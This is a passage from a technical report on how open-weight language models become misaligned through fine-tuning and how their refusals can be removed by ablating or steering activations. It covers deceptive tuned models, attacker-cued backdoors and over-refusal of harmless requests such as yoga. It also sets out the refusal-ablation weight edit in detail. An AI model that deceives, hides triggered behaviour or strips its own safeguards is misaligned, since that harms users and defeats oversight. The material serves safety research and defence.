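Misalignment also spreads more easily to some requests than to others. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They trained a separate model on bad replies from each of the 12 combinations, then tested each model on all 12. Misalignment usually spread more strongly to the same task in another subject than to another task in the same subject. A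 model trained on bad medical advice, for example, would probably show more misalignment in financial advice than in medical summaries. A provider that tests a medical model only on medical questions could miss misalignment in other subjects.

### What a misalignment rate measures

Most studies of emergent misalignment have reused the original test, in which a model judge scores answers to a few open-ended questions and the researchers report one rate of misaligned answers. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a larger test, EMERGE, to find out what that rate leaves out. They fine-tuned each of eight open-weight models separately on 13 data sets known to cause emergent misalignment, which gave 104 tuned models. The test has 3,202 questions covering eight behaviours, from deception and discrimination to help with chemical, biological, radiological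 and nuclear weapons.

Domingues and colleagues removed test questions about the subject of each model's training, because a model that learned to give bad medical advice and then gives more of it has not generalised. For 12 of the 13 data sets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good replies. The controls barely changed, so neither the test questions themselves nor fine-tuning in general is likely to have caused the misalignment.

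If *r* is the share of replies that show a given behaviour, the benchmark reports the shift

Δ = (*r* after training − *r* before) / (1 − *r* before)

The denominator is how much worse the model could still have become. The same rise of 20 percentage points therefore gives a shift of 0.5 for a model that goes from deceiving in 60 per cent of cases to 80 per cent, but 0.2 for one that goes from 0 to 20 per cent. The large shifts for deception partly reflect this, because the models already scored between 46 and 70 per cent on those questions before training.

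| Model | Average shift, all behaviours | Deception | CBRN | Change in refusal rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.176 | −6.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.080 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.036 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.035 | +2.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.024 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.053 | −1.6 |
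| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.000 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.0 |

The last two columns are the most informative about misuse. Training that made models deceptive had little effect on how often they refused, and less effect on CBRN answers than on most other behaviours. Emergent misalignment makes an assistant untrustworthy, which is a different problem from an assistant that obediently helps with a weapon.

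The extreme results are the least certain. Ministral lost 6.7 points on ordinary capability tests, so some of its bad answers may be mistakes. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, but it has an unusual architecture and the LoRA training reached only part of it, so another form of training might affect it more.

Domingues and colleagues gave the original eight questions to the same 104 models. The resulting rate tracked the average shift fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but was much worse at showing which behaviours had changed. When two tuned models had identical rates on the eight questions, their largest difference on any one behaviour was typically 0.28, four times what chance variation in the questions would produce. The models trained on insecure code scored 0.00 on the eight questions, so a provider using only those questions would have passed all of these models, even though discrimination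 had shifted by 0.18 on average. The zero scores are consistent with the results of Betley and colleagues, who found the effect strongest in a model that EMERGE did not include. The benchmark also has weaknesses, since Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once and relied on a single person to check the model judges.

### Why screening each example is not enough

A provider could reject every misaligned training example and still end up with a misaligned model. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) describes four small open-weight models trained on replies that were appropriate in context. One training set recommended choosing animals by sex, which is normal in livestock breeding, and the matching test questions were about fairness between men and women at work and elsewhere. Similar pairs covered privacy and physical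 safety. Each pair had 1,000 training examples and 1,000 test questions, and the researchers used a model judge to remove any training example that was itself misaligned.

| Test subject | What the training examples covered | Misaligned replies before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | Selecting animals by sex | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Privacy | Keeping and sharing research data or open-source code | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
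| Physical safety | Factual accounts of dangerous acts, such as animals leaping from cliffs | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

The ranges cover the four models. Bakman and colleagues call the effect context confusion, because the model carries a behaviour into a setting where it is wrong. A filter that checks each reply against its own prompt would find nothing to reject here. Tests on the finished model can also miss the problem. On the eight questions usually used to test for emergent misalignment, at most 2 per cent of the tuned models' replies were misaligned. Microsoft's published test categories include hate and fairness, which might catch the gender effect, but not privacy.

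Bakman and colleagues designed the training and test questions to resemble each other, so these rates don't estimate how often ordinary customers would cause the problem. Rewording the privacy questions lowered the misalignment rate but left it well above its starting level, so shared vocabulary explains only part of the effect. They also report context confusion with Dolly, a public data set that was not designed for this purpose.

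Misalignment can also pass from one model to another through text that seems unrelated to it. Askin and colleagues trained a "teacher" model to be misaligned, had it answer harmless prompts, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the answers. The copy picked up some of the misalignment, an effect called subliminal learning. Checking the answers would not reveal the misalignment, but knowing which model wrote them might.

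Customers may also cause harm on purpose. In 2023, researchers found that hosted fine-tuning could weaken a closed model's refusals, according to a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that an attacker's data set may contain nothing that looks harmful, and that the resulting model may pass tests because it misbehaves only when given a cue that the attacker alone knows. Providers therefore need defences that don't depend on spotting harmful examples in the data.

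### Defences during training

Because the provider runs the training, it can change how the model learns. Kaczér and colleagues compared several such changes on open models, using data sets of harmful code, legal, medical and security examples. They wanted a defence that prevented broad misalignment but still let customers train the model for ordinary tasks.

One method penalises the model for drifting away from its original behaviour:

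loss = error on the customer's examples + λ · D(tuned model, original model)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the two models' token probabilities differ, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty was effective against broad misalignment. But it also discourages good changes, and the model did poorly on an invented arithmetic task that required it to depart from its usual behavior. Kaczér and colleagues also cite earlier work in which misalignment appeared after a little further training without the penalty. Someone who has the weights can remove the penalty, which a hosted customer can't do.

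Two other methods push the model towards bad behaviour during training. Preventive steering adds a vector associated with malice to the activations, and inoculation prompting adds an instruction to misbehave. Because the vector or instruction already supplies the push, training is less likely to build the trait into the weights, and the provider removes the push afterwards. Both methods sharply reduced misalignment when the model learned by imitating examples, though inoculation prompting worked less well on a 7-billion-parameter model than on a 32-billion one. In reinforcement learning, where the model learns from graded attempts, adding a malicious trait could stop the model from learning the task at all.

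The remaining approach mixes good examples into the customer's data. Random ones helped only somewhat and made replies less coherent. Kaczér and colleagues got better results by choosing examples that misaligned models find unlikely:

*s* = (*L* misaligned − *L* aligned) / (*L* aligned + ε)

*L* is a model's average error per token on the example, and ε is a small number that keeps very low errors from dominating the ranking. If the misaligned models have an average error of 3.0 on a reply and the aligned model has 2.0, the score is about 0.5. If the errors are 2.2 and 2.0, the score is about 0.1, and the example is less useful. Many of the top-scoring examples were refusals. Training on them made the model's answers to general questions less coherent, so the researchers filtered them out.

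| Defence | Prevents broad misalignment | Learns harmless tasks | Can still learn a narrow bad behaviour | Stays coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for drift | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Preventive steering | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Inoculation prompting | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Random good examples | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Selected good examples | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

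Kaczér and colleagues count the fourth column as a benefit, because a defence that blocks unusual behaviour may hinder legitimate customers. The column is a drawback for preventing misuse, because a customer who wants one specific harmful behaviour could still train it in unless the provider's screening or tests catch it.

It is also unclear whether selected examples would prevent context confusion. Bakman and colleagues mixed up to 4,000 general safety examples into their privacy training, four times the size of the original data set, but this did not reliably reduce the misalignment. Good examples from the affected subject worked, either in the training data or in the finished model's prompt. But a provider would have to guess where the customer's data might cause problems to choose those examples.

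Emergent misalignment looks easier to repair after training. Askin and colleagues found that training on good replies from almost any subject and task brought it close to zero. A provider could do this before releasing a tuned model, though some repairs leave misalignment that reappears when a prompt resembles the original training data.

### Effects that do not require the weights

A customer who controls only the training data can lastingly change a model's behaviour, make it broadly misaligned and weaken its refusals. Where a provider sells fine-tuning for the same model, these effects by themselves don't count as risks added by open weights. The same probably applies to context confusion, since its training data would pass an ordinary filter, but Bakman and colleagues did not test it on a hosted service.

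Weight access lets someone train on data that a provider would reject, leave out the provider's defences, and use a model that would fail the provider's tests. It also lets them keep the tuned model. A company that tuned GPT-4o on OpenAI's service will lose that model in January 2027, but a tuned copy of Llama on the company's own machines will keep working.

It is harder to say how much more harm this freedom allows. The 2026 experiments by Domingues, Bakman, Kaczér, Askin and their colleagues all used open-weight models, so their results describe training without a provider's checks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b allows a direct comparison, because anyone can download it and Microsoft also lists it for hosted fine-tuning. Researchers could try to train it on the same data both ways and record which jobs the service refused, which tuned models it blocked, and how the models it allowed compared with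 those trained privately.

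## Removing the refusal direction

Someone who has the weights can stop a model from refusing without fine-tuning it. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) reports finding a direction in the activations of each chat model tested that could be removed to suppress refusals, leaving general ability almost unchanged. Researchers have since disputed whether each model has only one such direction.

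### How the projection works

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on a group of harmful requests and a group of harmless ones, recorded the residual stream, and averaged the vectors within each group. Averaging cancels much of what is specific to individual requests, so the difference between the two averages mainly reflects how the harmful group differs from the harmless one. Scaling that difference to length one gives the refusal direction, *r*.

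In a real model these vectors have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the harmful requests average (5, 6) and the harmless ones (2, 2), the difference is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives *r* = (0.6, 0.8).

Ablation removes from each activation *x* the part that lies along *r*:

*x*′ = *x* − *r*(*r*·*x*)

The dot product *r*·*x* multiplies matching entries and adds the results, which measures how far *x* extends along *r*. If *r* = (0.6, 0.8) and *x* = (2, 1), then *r*·*x* = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2*r*, or (1.2, 1.6), from *x* leaves *x*′ = (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of *x*′ with *r* is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so *x*′ has no component along the refusal direction. An activation that already has no such component would pass through unchanged, which is one reason to expect little effect on ordinary requests.

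Applying the formula this way means intercepting the activations whenever the model runs. Editing the weights can make the change permanent. This works because the residual stream is a sum, and removing the component along *r* from a sum gives the same result as removing it from each part and then adding. Suppose the vector (2, 1) came from a starting value of (2, −1) and an update of (0, 2). Removing the component along *r* from each gives (1.76, −1.32) and (−0.96, 0.72), which add up to (0.8, −0.6), the same result as removing it from (2, 1) directly.

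It is therefore enough to prevent every part of the model from writing along *r* in the first place. Where a weight matrix *W* writes to the residual stream, the edit replaces it with

*W*′ = *W* − *r*(*r*ᵀ*W*)

For any input *h*, the new matrix produces *Wh* − *r*(*r*·*Wh*), which is the old output with its component along *r* removed. Arditi and colleagues show that the two versions of the intervention are equivalent. The correction has the same form as a rank-one LoRA, but it is computed from averages instead of learned through training, and it requires no examples of harmful replies. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost for a model with 70 billion parameters at less than five dollars.

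### Refusals before and after

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. The main benchmark had 100 harmful requests in ten categories, including malware, fraud, harassment and privacy. The unedited models refused nearly all the requests. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusal rates, and the models produced replies that a separate classifier classified as unsafe. The researchers used the classifier as well as a search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", because a reply without such a phrase may still be harmless or incoherent.

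The researchers also tested the reverse by adding the unscaled difference between the two averages to the activations. This made the models refuse 100 harmless requests that they would normally have answered. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. This test matters because removing a direction might stop refusals simply by damaging the model, but damage would not explain why adding the same direction produces fluent refusals of harmless requests.

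The table compares removing the refusal direction with prompting attacks on six of the models, using a second benchmark of 159 harmful requests. It shows the share of requests each model answered, according to a classifier. The system prompt is the set of instructions that a developer or host places before the conversation. The last column gives the best result from up to three methods that search for a new prompt for each request.

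| Model | Unedited, with system prompt | Edited, with system prompt | Edited, without it | Best tailored prompts, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% | 34.5% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% | 83.5% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% | 54.5% |

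For the two smaller Qwen models, the edit worked about as well as tailored prompts. For the Llama-2 models, it did worse than the prompts when the system prompt was kept, and much better when it was omitted. A host can require its system prompt, but someone running the weights can omit it, so much of the advantage for Llama-2 came from being able to both edit the weights and omit the system prompt. The unedited models' rates were measured with the system prompt, so it's unclear how much of the rise came from the edit and how much from omitting the system prompt.

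The comparison also favors prompting in one respect, because the most effective prompt search used the model's gradients, which customers of a closed service don't have. But none of the attacks in the table used hundreds of demonstrations, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. The figures show that the edit could work about as well as strong prompting attacks, or better, on models of that period, but they don't measure the gap today.

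### Effects on general ability

An edit that made a model compliant but incoherent would add little risk. Arditi and colleagues therefore compared the edited and original models on standard tests. MMLU covers knowledge of many academic subjects, ARC has science questions, GSM8K has school mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA checks whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. These are the scores for the largest model in each family, before and after the edit:

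| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 51.5 → 51.7 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 64.9 → 65.6 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Llama-2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 65.4 → 65.2 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama-3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 71.8 → 71.5 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 67.6 → 67.2 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |

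Scores on the first three tests rose about as often as they fell, mostly by less than one point. TruthfulQA scores fell for every model. Arditi and colleagues note that many of its questions concern misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss. The drop may therefore be part of the same change in behaviour rather than a general loss of ability.

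Some of the loss seems to come from an imprecise choice of direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner et al., 2025) used optimisation to search for directions that control refusal while changing harmless replies as little as possible. Removing the difference between averages cut Gemma 2 9B's TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing the optimised direction cut it to 56.7. Across seven models, the optimised directions reduced the loss by about 40 per cent on average.

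### One direction or many

Arditi and colleagues describe their direction as necessary and sufficient for refusal. Their experiments support this in a limited sense, since removing the direction suppressed refusal and adding it caused refusal. But neither result rules out other directions with the same effects. The researchers treat the finding as proof that such a direction exists and leave open whether it represents refusal, harm or something else.

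Wollschläger and colleagues found many others. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they identified whole cones of directions that controlled refusal. A cone contains every combination

λ₁*b*₁ + λ₂*b*₂ + … + λₙ*b*ₙ, with no λ below zero and at least one above it

where the *b* vectors are at right angles to one another. In the two-entry example, *b*₁ = (1, 0) and *b*₂ = (0, 1) would give a cone that fills the upper-right quarter of the plane, and (0.6, 0.8) would be one of the infinitely many directions inside it. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. The weakest directions in a cone lost much of their effect as dimensions were added, more quickly in small models than in large ones, so a five-dimensional cone does not contain five equally good switches.

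Perpendicular directions might still belong to a single mechanism. Removing one doesn't change the strength of the other at that point in the network, but later layers compute new values from what remains. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two perpendicular directions, the other became weaker in later layers. They then searched for directions that did not affect each other's strength in any layer and found several, each of which could suppress refusal to some extent. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions at once suppressed refusal more often, which suggests that they act on partly separate mechanisms.

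The requests used to find a direction also affect the result. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for eleven kinds of refusal in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Six concerned safety or content policy, such as hate speech and help with crime. Of the other five, two covered things the model can't do or be, two covered incomplete or unanswerable requests, and one covered harmless requests that models refuse by mistake.

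Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. Joad and colleagues found typical values of 0.4 to 0.6, with some pairs close to 0. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for refusals of incomplete or impossible requests.

Adding these directions had nearly the same effect on how often the models refused. The test set contained 100 requests that the model should refuse and 100 that it should answer, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each group. In Gemma 2 9B, adding any of the eleven directions raised refusals to at least 92 per cent in both groups. Most exceptions involved the direction for incomplete requests, which hardly changed the refusal rate in Qwen 7B. The wording of the refusals depended on which direction was added. Directions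 from requests that treat the model as a person produced replies about not being human, and those from safety refusals produced replies about harm or illegality.

Removing the directions gave less uniform results. On a pooled set of requests that the models had refused, removing a single direction turned fewer than a quarter of the refusals into other replies for most of the eleven directions. Removing one direction computed from a mixture of all eleven kinds of refusal did so for 69.5 per cent of refusals in Llama 3 8B, 81.1 per cent in Gemma 2 9B and 87.1 per cent in Qwen 7B. Removing one mixed direction could hardly have had such a large effect unless the eleven kinds had something in common.

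The evidence is less clear on how badly the individual directions transfer. In the pooled test, removing the main safety direction eliminated only 1.8 to 14.1 per cent of refusals. But Joad and colleagues also report that when they removed a safety direction, refusals of safety requests collapsed, while refusal rates for incomplete, unanswerable, unsupported and humanizing requests were still roughly 30 to 50 per cent. The two tests used different requests, but that alone does not obviously explain such a large gap.

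*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals of unanswerable requests with refusals of unsafe ones. Son and colleagues wrote 213 groups of four similar requests. Each group contained an unanswerable request (for example, one about something fictional), an unsafe request, and a close variant of each that the model should answer. Most of the directions that Joad and colleagues compared had been measured against the same set of harmless requests, which could make them look more alike than they are. Son and colleagues avoided this by subtracting a separate matched control from each refusal.

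In six models (three originals and three retrained versions), the directions for the two reasons had a peak cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79. Two unit vectors with cosine similarity *c* each have a component of √((1 + *c*)/2) along the line midway between them. That component is 0.92 for a similarity of 0.70, and 0.87 for a similarity of 0.5, which is typical of the eleven directions. The directions can therefore be measurably distinct and still lie mostly along a shared line.

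The shared part of the two directions made general refusal words such as "sorry" more likely. The directions differed markedly only in the last layers, where one made language about uncertainty more likely and the other made language about law and privacy more likely. Son and colleagues describe refusal as a process in which the model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason. This would explain why removing one direction can stop many kinds of refusal, and why adding different directions changes the stated reason more than the decision.

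The evidence supports a narrower claim than the 2024 paper's title. In many chat models, refusals share a large component, and removing one well-chosen direction can suppress most refusals of harmful requests. But that direction isn't unique, and removing one found with a single kind of request may leave other kinds of refusal in place. Usable refusal directions also exist in models designed differently from those first tested. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) reports one in each of three models that send each token through only some of their internal sub-networks, including GPT-OSS-20B, which had resisted earlier demonstrations.

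### Refusing a request and recognising harm

The original method compares harmful requests that models mostly refuse with harmless ones that they mostly answer, so the difference it finds could reflect the harm in the request, the coming refusal, or both. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by looking at harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused.

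In a study of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, activations at the last token of the user's request grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn, they grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse. Directions computed at the two places were very different, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2.

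Zhao and colleagues then devised a test in which the two directions should have opposite effects. They followed each request with a question about whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

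A model with its refusal direction removed may still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones internally, but the distinction no longer leads it to refuse. Similarly, when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, the models complied, but their internal measure of harmfulness barely changed.

### What the edit cannot supply

Removing the refusal direction makes a model less likely to refuse requests, but it doesn't add facts about chemistry or computer security. The edit only subtracts one component from what the model writes to its residual stream.

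Removing the refusal direction might also make some answers less reliable. Son and colleagues suggest that refusals of unsafe requests and of questions the model can't answer share a component, and that intervening on it could affect both. A model edited this way might invent an answer where the original would have said it didn't know. Their behavioural tests added refusal directions rather than removing them, so this remains a prediction, though it would fit the lower TruthfulQA scores.

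Demonstrations have to outweigh the model's training in each new conversation, while the edit applies the same operation to every prompt and leaves the whole prompt free for documents or code. The edit still works better on some requests and models than others, as the results with and without a system prompt show.

Prompts can sometimes suppress the refusal direction too. In a small Qwen model, Arditi and colleagues appended a specially constructed string to 128 harmful requests. This lowered the component along the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. Parts of the model that normally attended to the harmful request shifted their attention to the added string. This was one string and one model, but Wollschläger and colleagues also found strings that suppressed one of their independently acting directions. Those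 strings got past refusal 36 per cent of the time, about as often as removing that direction did. In these cases, access to the weights offered a more dependable way to reach a mechanism that prompts could already reach.

### Uses in research

Researchers can also use the direction to measure refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) tracks how closely activations align with it to study whether the format of a question changes refusal. The answer matters for interpreting safety tests, since a model may reveal knowledge on a multiple-choice test that it would decline to give in an open-ended reply. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) uses refusal directions derived from general harmful requests to examine how six open-weight models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts. If those replies depend on the same internal signal as refusals to help with a crime, developers may need to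 train the two responses separately.

Zhao and colleagues turned the separate harmfulness signal into a detector called Latent Guard, which reads the model's activations as it processes a request and needs no second model. On Qwen2 7B, Latent Guard correctly classified 75.0 per cent of harmful requests whose persuasive wording had got the model to comply, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a model trained for such screening. On requests placed inside a jailbreak template, Latent Guard classified 53.5 per cent correctly and Llama Guard 3 classified 91.4 per cent. Fine-tuning the model to comply with harmful requests barely altered the signal, so a host could also use the detector to check fine-tuned models.

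## Steering activations

Steering adds a component to a model's activations rather than removing one, as ablation does. Researchers have used it to change behaviours including refusal, flattery, answers to personality tests, and how often a model says that someone may be testing it.

### How steering works

If *v* is a token's vector in the residual stream at some layer, steering replaces it with

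*v*′ = *v* + *m*·*d*

where *d* is a direction associated with a concept and *m* is the strength. The product *m*·*d* is the steering vector. A positive *m* makes the concept more likely to appear in the reply, and a negative *m* makes it less likely.

In the ablation example, *d* = (0.6, 0.8) and *v* = (2, 1). Steering with *m* = 2 gives (3.2, 2.6), doubling the component along *d* from 2 to 4. Steering with *m* = −2 gives (0.8, −0.6), the same result as ablation, but only because this *v* has a component of exactly 2 along *d*. Ablation subtracts whatever component each activation has along *d*, while ordinary steering adds the same vector every time, so it can remove too little of that component from one activation and too much from another.

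Researchers usually estimate *d* the way Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction, by subtracting the average activations for texts that don't show the concept from the average for texts that do. For a personality trait, the two groups might contain the same questions, answered in one group as someone with the trait would answer and in the other in the opposite way. Other methods start from similar texts but train a vector to make the desired replies more likely.

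A large *m* damages the replies. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) steered models towards various personas and asked them yes-or-no questions. Beyond a certain strength, the probability of an answer that fitted the persona drifted to chance (50 per cent), even when the prompt contained many demonstrations of the persona. In Llama-3.1-8B, the range in which steering worked predictably was twice as wide for psychopathy as for moral nihilism. They suggest that a very large *m* moves the activations outside the region where the link between *d* and the concept holds. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) got empty replies from Qwen3-32B at some combinations of strength and layer.

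The effect of steering also depends on the layer. In each model that Bigelow and colleagues studied in detail, steering worked best at one layer and had almost no effect at many others.

### Demonstrations and steering in one equation

Demonstrations can push a model towards the same personas as steering, so the two methods may work in related ways. Bigelow and colleagues describe both with Bayes' rule, the rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. They suppose that the model assigns some probability to a concept *c*, such as "the assistant has this persona", and the rest to its opposite. They call this probability the model's belief in the concept and measure it by how likely the model is to give an answer that fits the persona.

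If *x* is the prompt, Bayes' rule in terms of odds is

log [ P(*c* | *x*) / P(not *c* | *x*) ] = log [ P(*c*) / P(not *c*) ] + log [ P(*x* | *c*) / P(*x* | not *c*) ]

The first term on the right is the prior, the log-odds of the concept before the model reads any demonstrations. The second term is the evidence, which measures how much better the concept explains the prompt than its opposite does.

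Demonstrations add to the evidence. If every demonstration counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to their number, *N*. But many-shot experiments have found power laws in which later demonstrations add less than earlier ones. If the *n*th demonstration adds *An*⁻ᵅ, with α between 0 and 1, the first *N* add up to about

*A* *N*¹⁻ᵅ / (1 − α) = γ*N*¹⁻ᵅ

where γ stands for *A* / (1 − α).

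Steering changes the prior. This part of the argument assumes that the log-odds of the concept rise in a straight line with the activation's component along *d*. Adding *m*·*d* then raises the log-odds by a fixed amount, *a*·*m*, whatever the prompt contains. The complete model is

log-odds = *a*·*m* + *b* + γ*N*¹⁻ᵅ

where *b* is the prior without steering. To find the number of demonstrations at which the concept reaches 50 per cent, set the log-odds to zero and solve for *N*:

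*N*\* = [ −(*a*·*m* + *b*) / γ ]^(1/(1 − α))

This example uses numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, not fitted to any model. Suppose the concept starts at 1 per cent, a log-odds of −4.6, and *N* demonstrations add 0.5 × √*N* to it. This is the equation above with *b* = −4.6, γ = 0.5 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the concept reaches 50 per cent when √*N* = 4.6 / 0.5 = 9.2, so *N* is about 85. If steering adds 2 to the log-odds, the demonstrations have to add only 2.6, so √*N* = 5.2 and *N* is about 27.

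| Steering shift in log-odds | No demonstrations | 27 demonstrations | 85 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.1% | 2% | 12% |
| 0 | 1% | 12% | 50% |
| +2 | 7% | 50% | 88% |

The effects of steering and demonstrations add in log-odds but not in probability. A shift of +2 in log-odds raises the probability by 6 percentage points when the prompt has no demonstrations and by 38 points when it has 27. Someone who tested this steering vector only on short prompts would badly underestimate its effect on long ones.

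### How well the equation predicts persona answers

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say a given statement. The sets covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. In each set, the answer that fit the persona was "yes" for half of the questions and "no" for the rest, so a model could not match the persona by always answering "yes".

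The main models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The researchers varied the steering strength and the number of demonstrations (0 to 128) in each model, and averaged the results for every combination over 100 random sequences of demonstrations. They then fitted *a*, *b*, γ and α separately for each model and persona. To check the fit, they held out a few neighbouring steering strengths at a time and predicted their results from the rest.

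Across the five personas, the predictions had an average correlation with the held-out results of 0.98 in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen and 0.97 in Gemma. The equation predicted the number of demonstrations needed to reach 50 per cent nearly as well, with correlations of 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma and 0.91 in Qwen. Llama-3.1-70B needed far fewer demonstrations than the smaller models, but the equation's predictions still had a correlation of 0.98 with its held-out results.

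In a further test on traits the models already tended to express, such as an interest in science, the correlation fell to 0.87. In another, where the models had to learn swapped labels for positive, neutral and negative financial news, it was 0.96.

These correlations show that the equation can estimate results at untested steering strengths for a model and persona that researchers have already measured. For a new persona, they would first have to fit the equation's four numbers again. The equation describes averages over many prompts better than results for individual prompts, and it fails at strengths large enough to make replies break down. In some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. Every demonstration in the persona tests matched the persona, so the tests don't cover the mixtures of harmful and benign demonstrations that Dai and Patel studied.

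If the equation also holds for willingness to answer harmful requests, a customer could often replace steering with more demonstrations. Steering would then help most where demonstrations no longer fit in the context window or have little effect. GPT-OSS-20B may be an example of the latter, since its compliance stayed low through 128 demonstrations. In the equation, a very small γ makes *N*\* very large but leaves the steering term unchanged. The persona results may not carry over, though, because a yes-or-no answer about personality is very different from a detailed reply to a harmful request.

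Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how a steering prompt changes a model's activations. They ran a reply written under the prompt through the model again without it, then subtracted one set of activations from the other. The prompt strongly affected some tokens and had almost no effect on others, whereas ordinary steering pushes every token equally. Bigelow's equation may therefore describe the overall behaviour correctly even though prompts and steering vectors change activations in different ways.

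### Prompting against steering

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering on 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts ranged from subjects such as the Golden Gate Bridge to features of computer code. The models answered ordinary instructions while each method tried to work the concept into the reply. A model judge gave every reply 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept (*C*), for relevance to the instruction (*I*) and for fluency (*F*). The overall score was

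3 / (1/*C* + 1/*I* + 1/*F*)

or zero if any of the three was zero. A fluent reply that clearly expresses the concept but barely addresses the instruction would score 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. Fluent text about the bridge that ignores the instruction would score 0.

Prompting had the highest average score, 0.894. The three forms of fine-tuning averaged between 0.615 and 0.741, and the best steering method, which learns its vector through training, averaged 0.543. Steering with the difference between two averages averaged 0.239. Prompting's score rose from about 0.7 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the best steering method did not improve, so the gap grew with model size in this one comparison.

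The difference between averages was nevertheless one of the best methods for detecting whether a text contained a concept. A direction that detects a concept well can therefore still be poor at producing it. Increasing the strength didn't solve this, because it made the outputs steadily less relevant to the instruction for every steering method.

Sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations down into many candidate directions, averaged only 0.165 in AxBench. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later found a better way to choose and label the directions. This raised the score close to that of LoRA fine-tuning, though it was still well below that of prompting.

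Two benchmarks from 2026 extend the comparison. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, varied how specific the target was. A general target might be to express autonomy, a more specific one to express it through self-directed choices, and the most specific to use the word "self-authored". The table gives the results for personality in Gemma-2-9B, on a scale from 0 to 4 that again combines concept, relevance and fluency.

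| Target | Prompt with three examples | Difference between averages | Vector learned through training |
|---|---|---|---|
| General trait | 3.10 | 3.10 | 3.04 |
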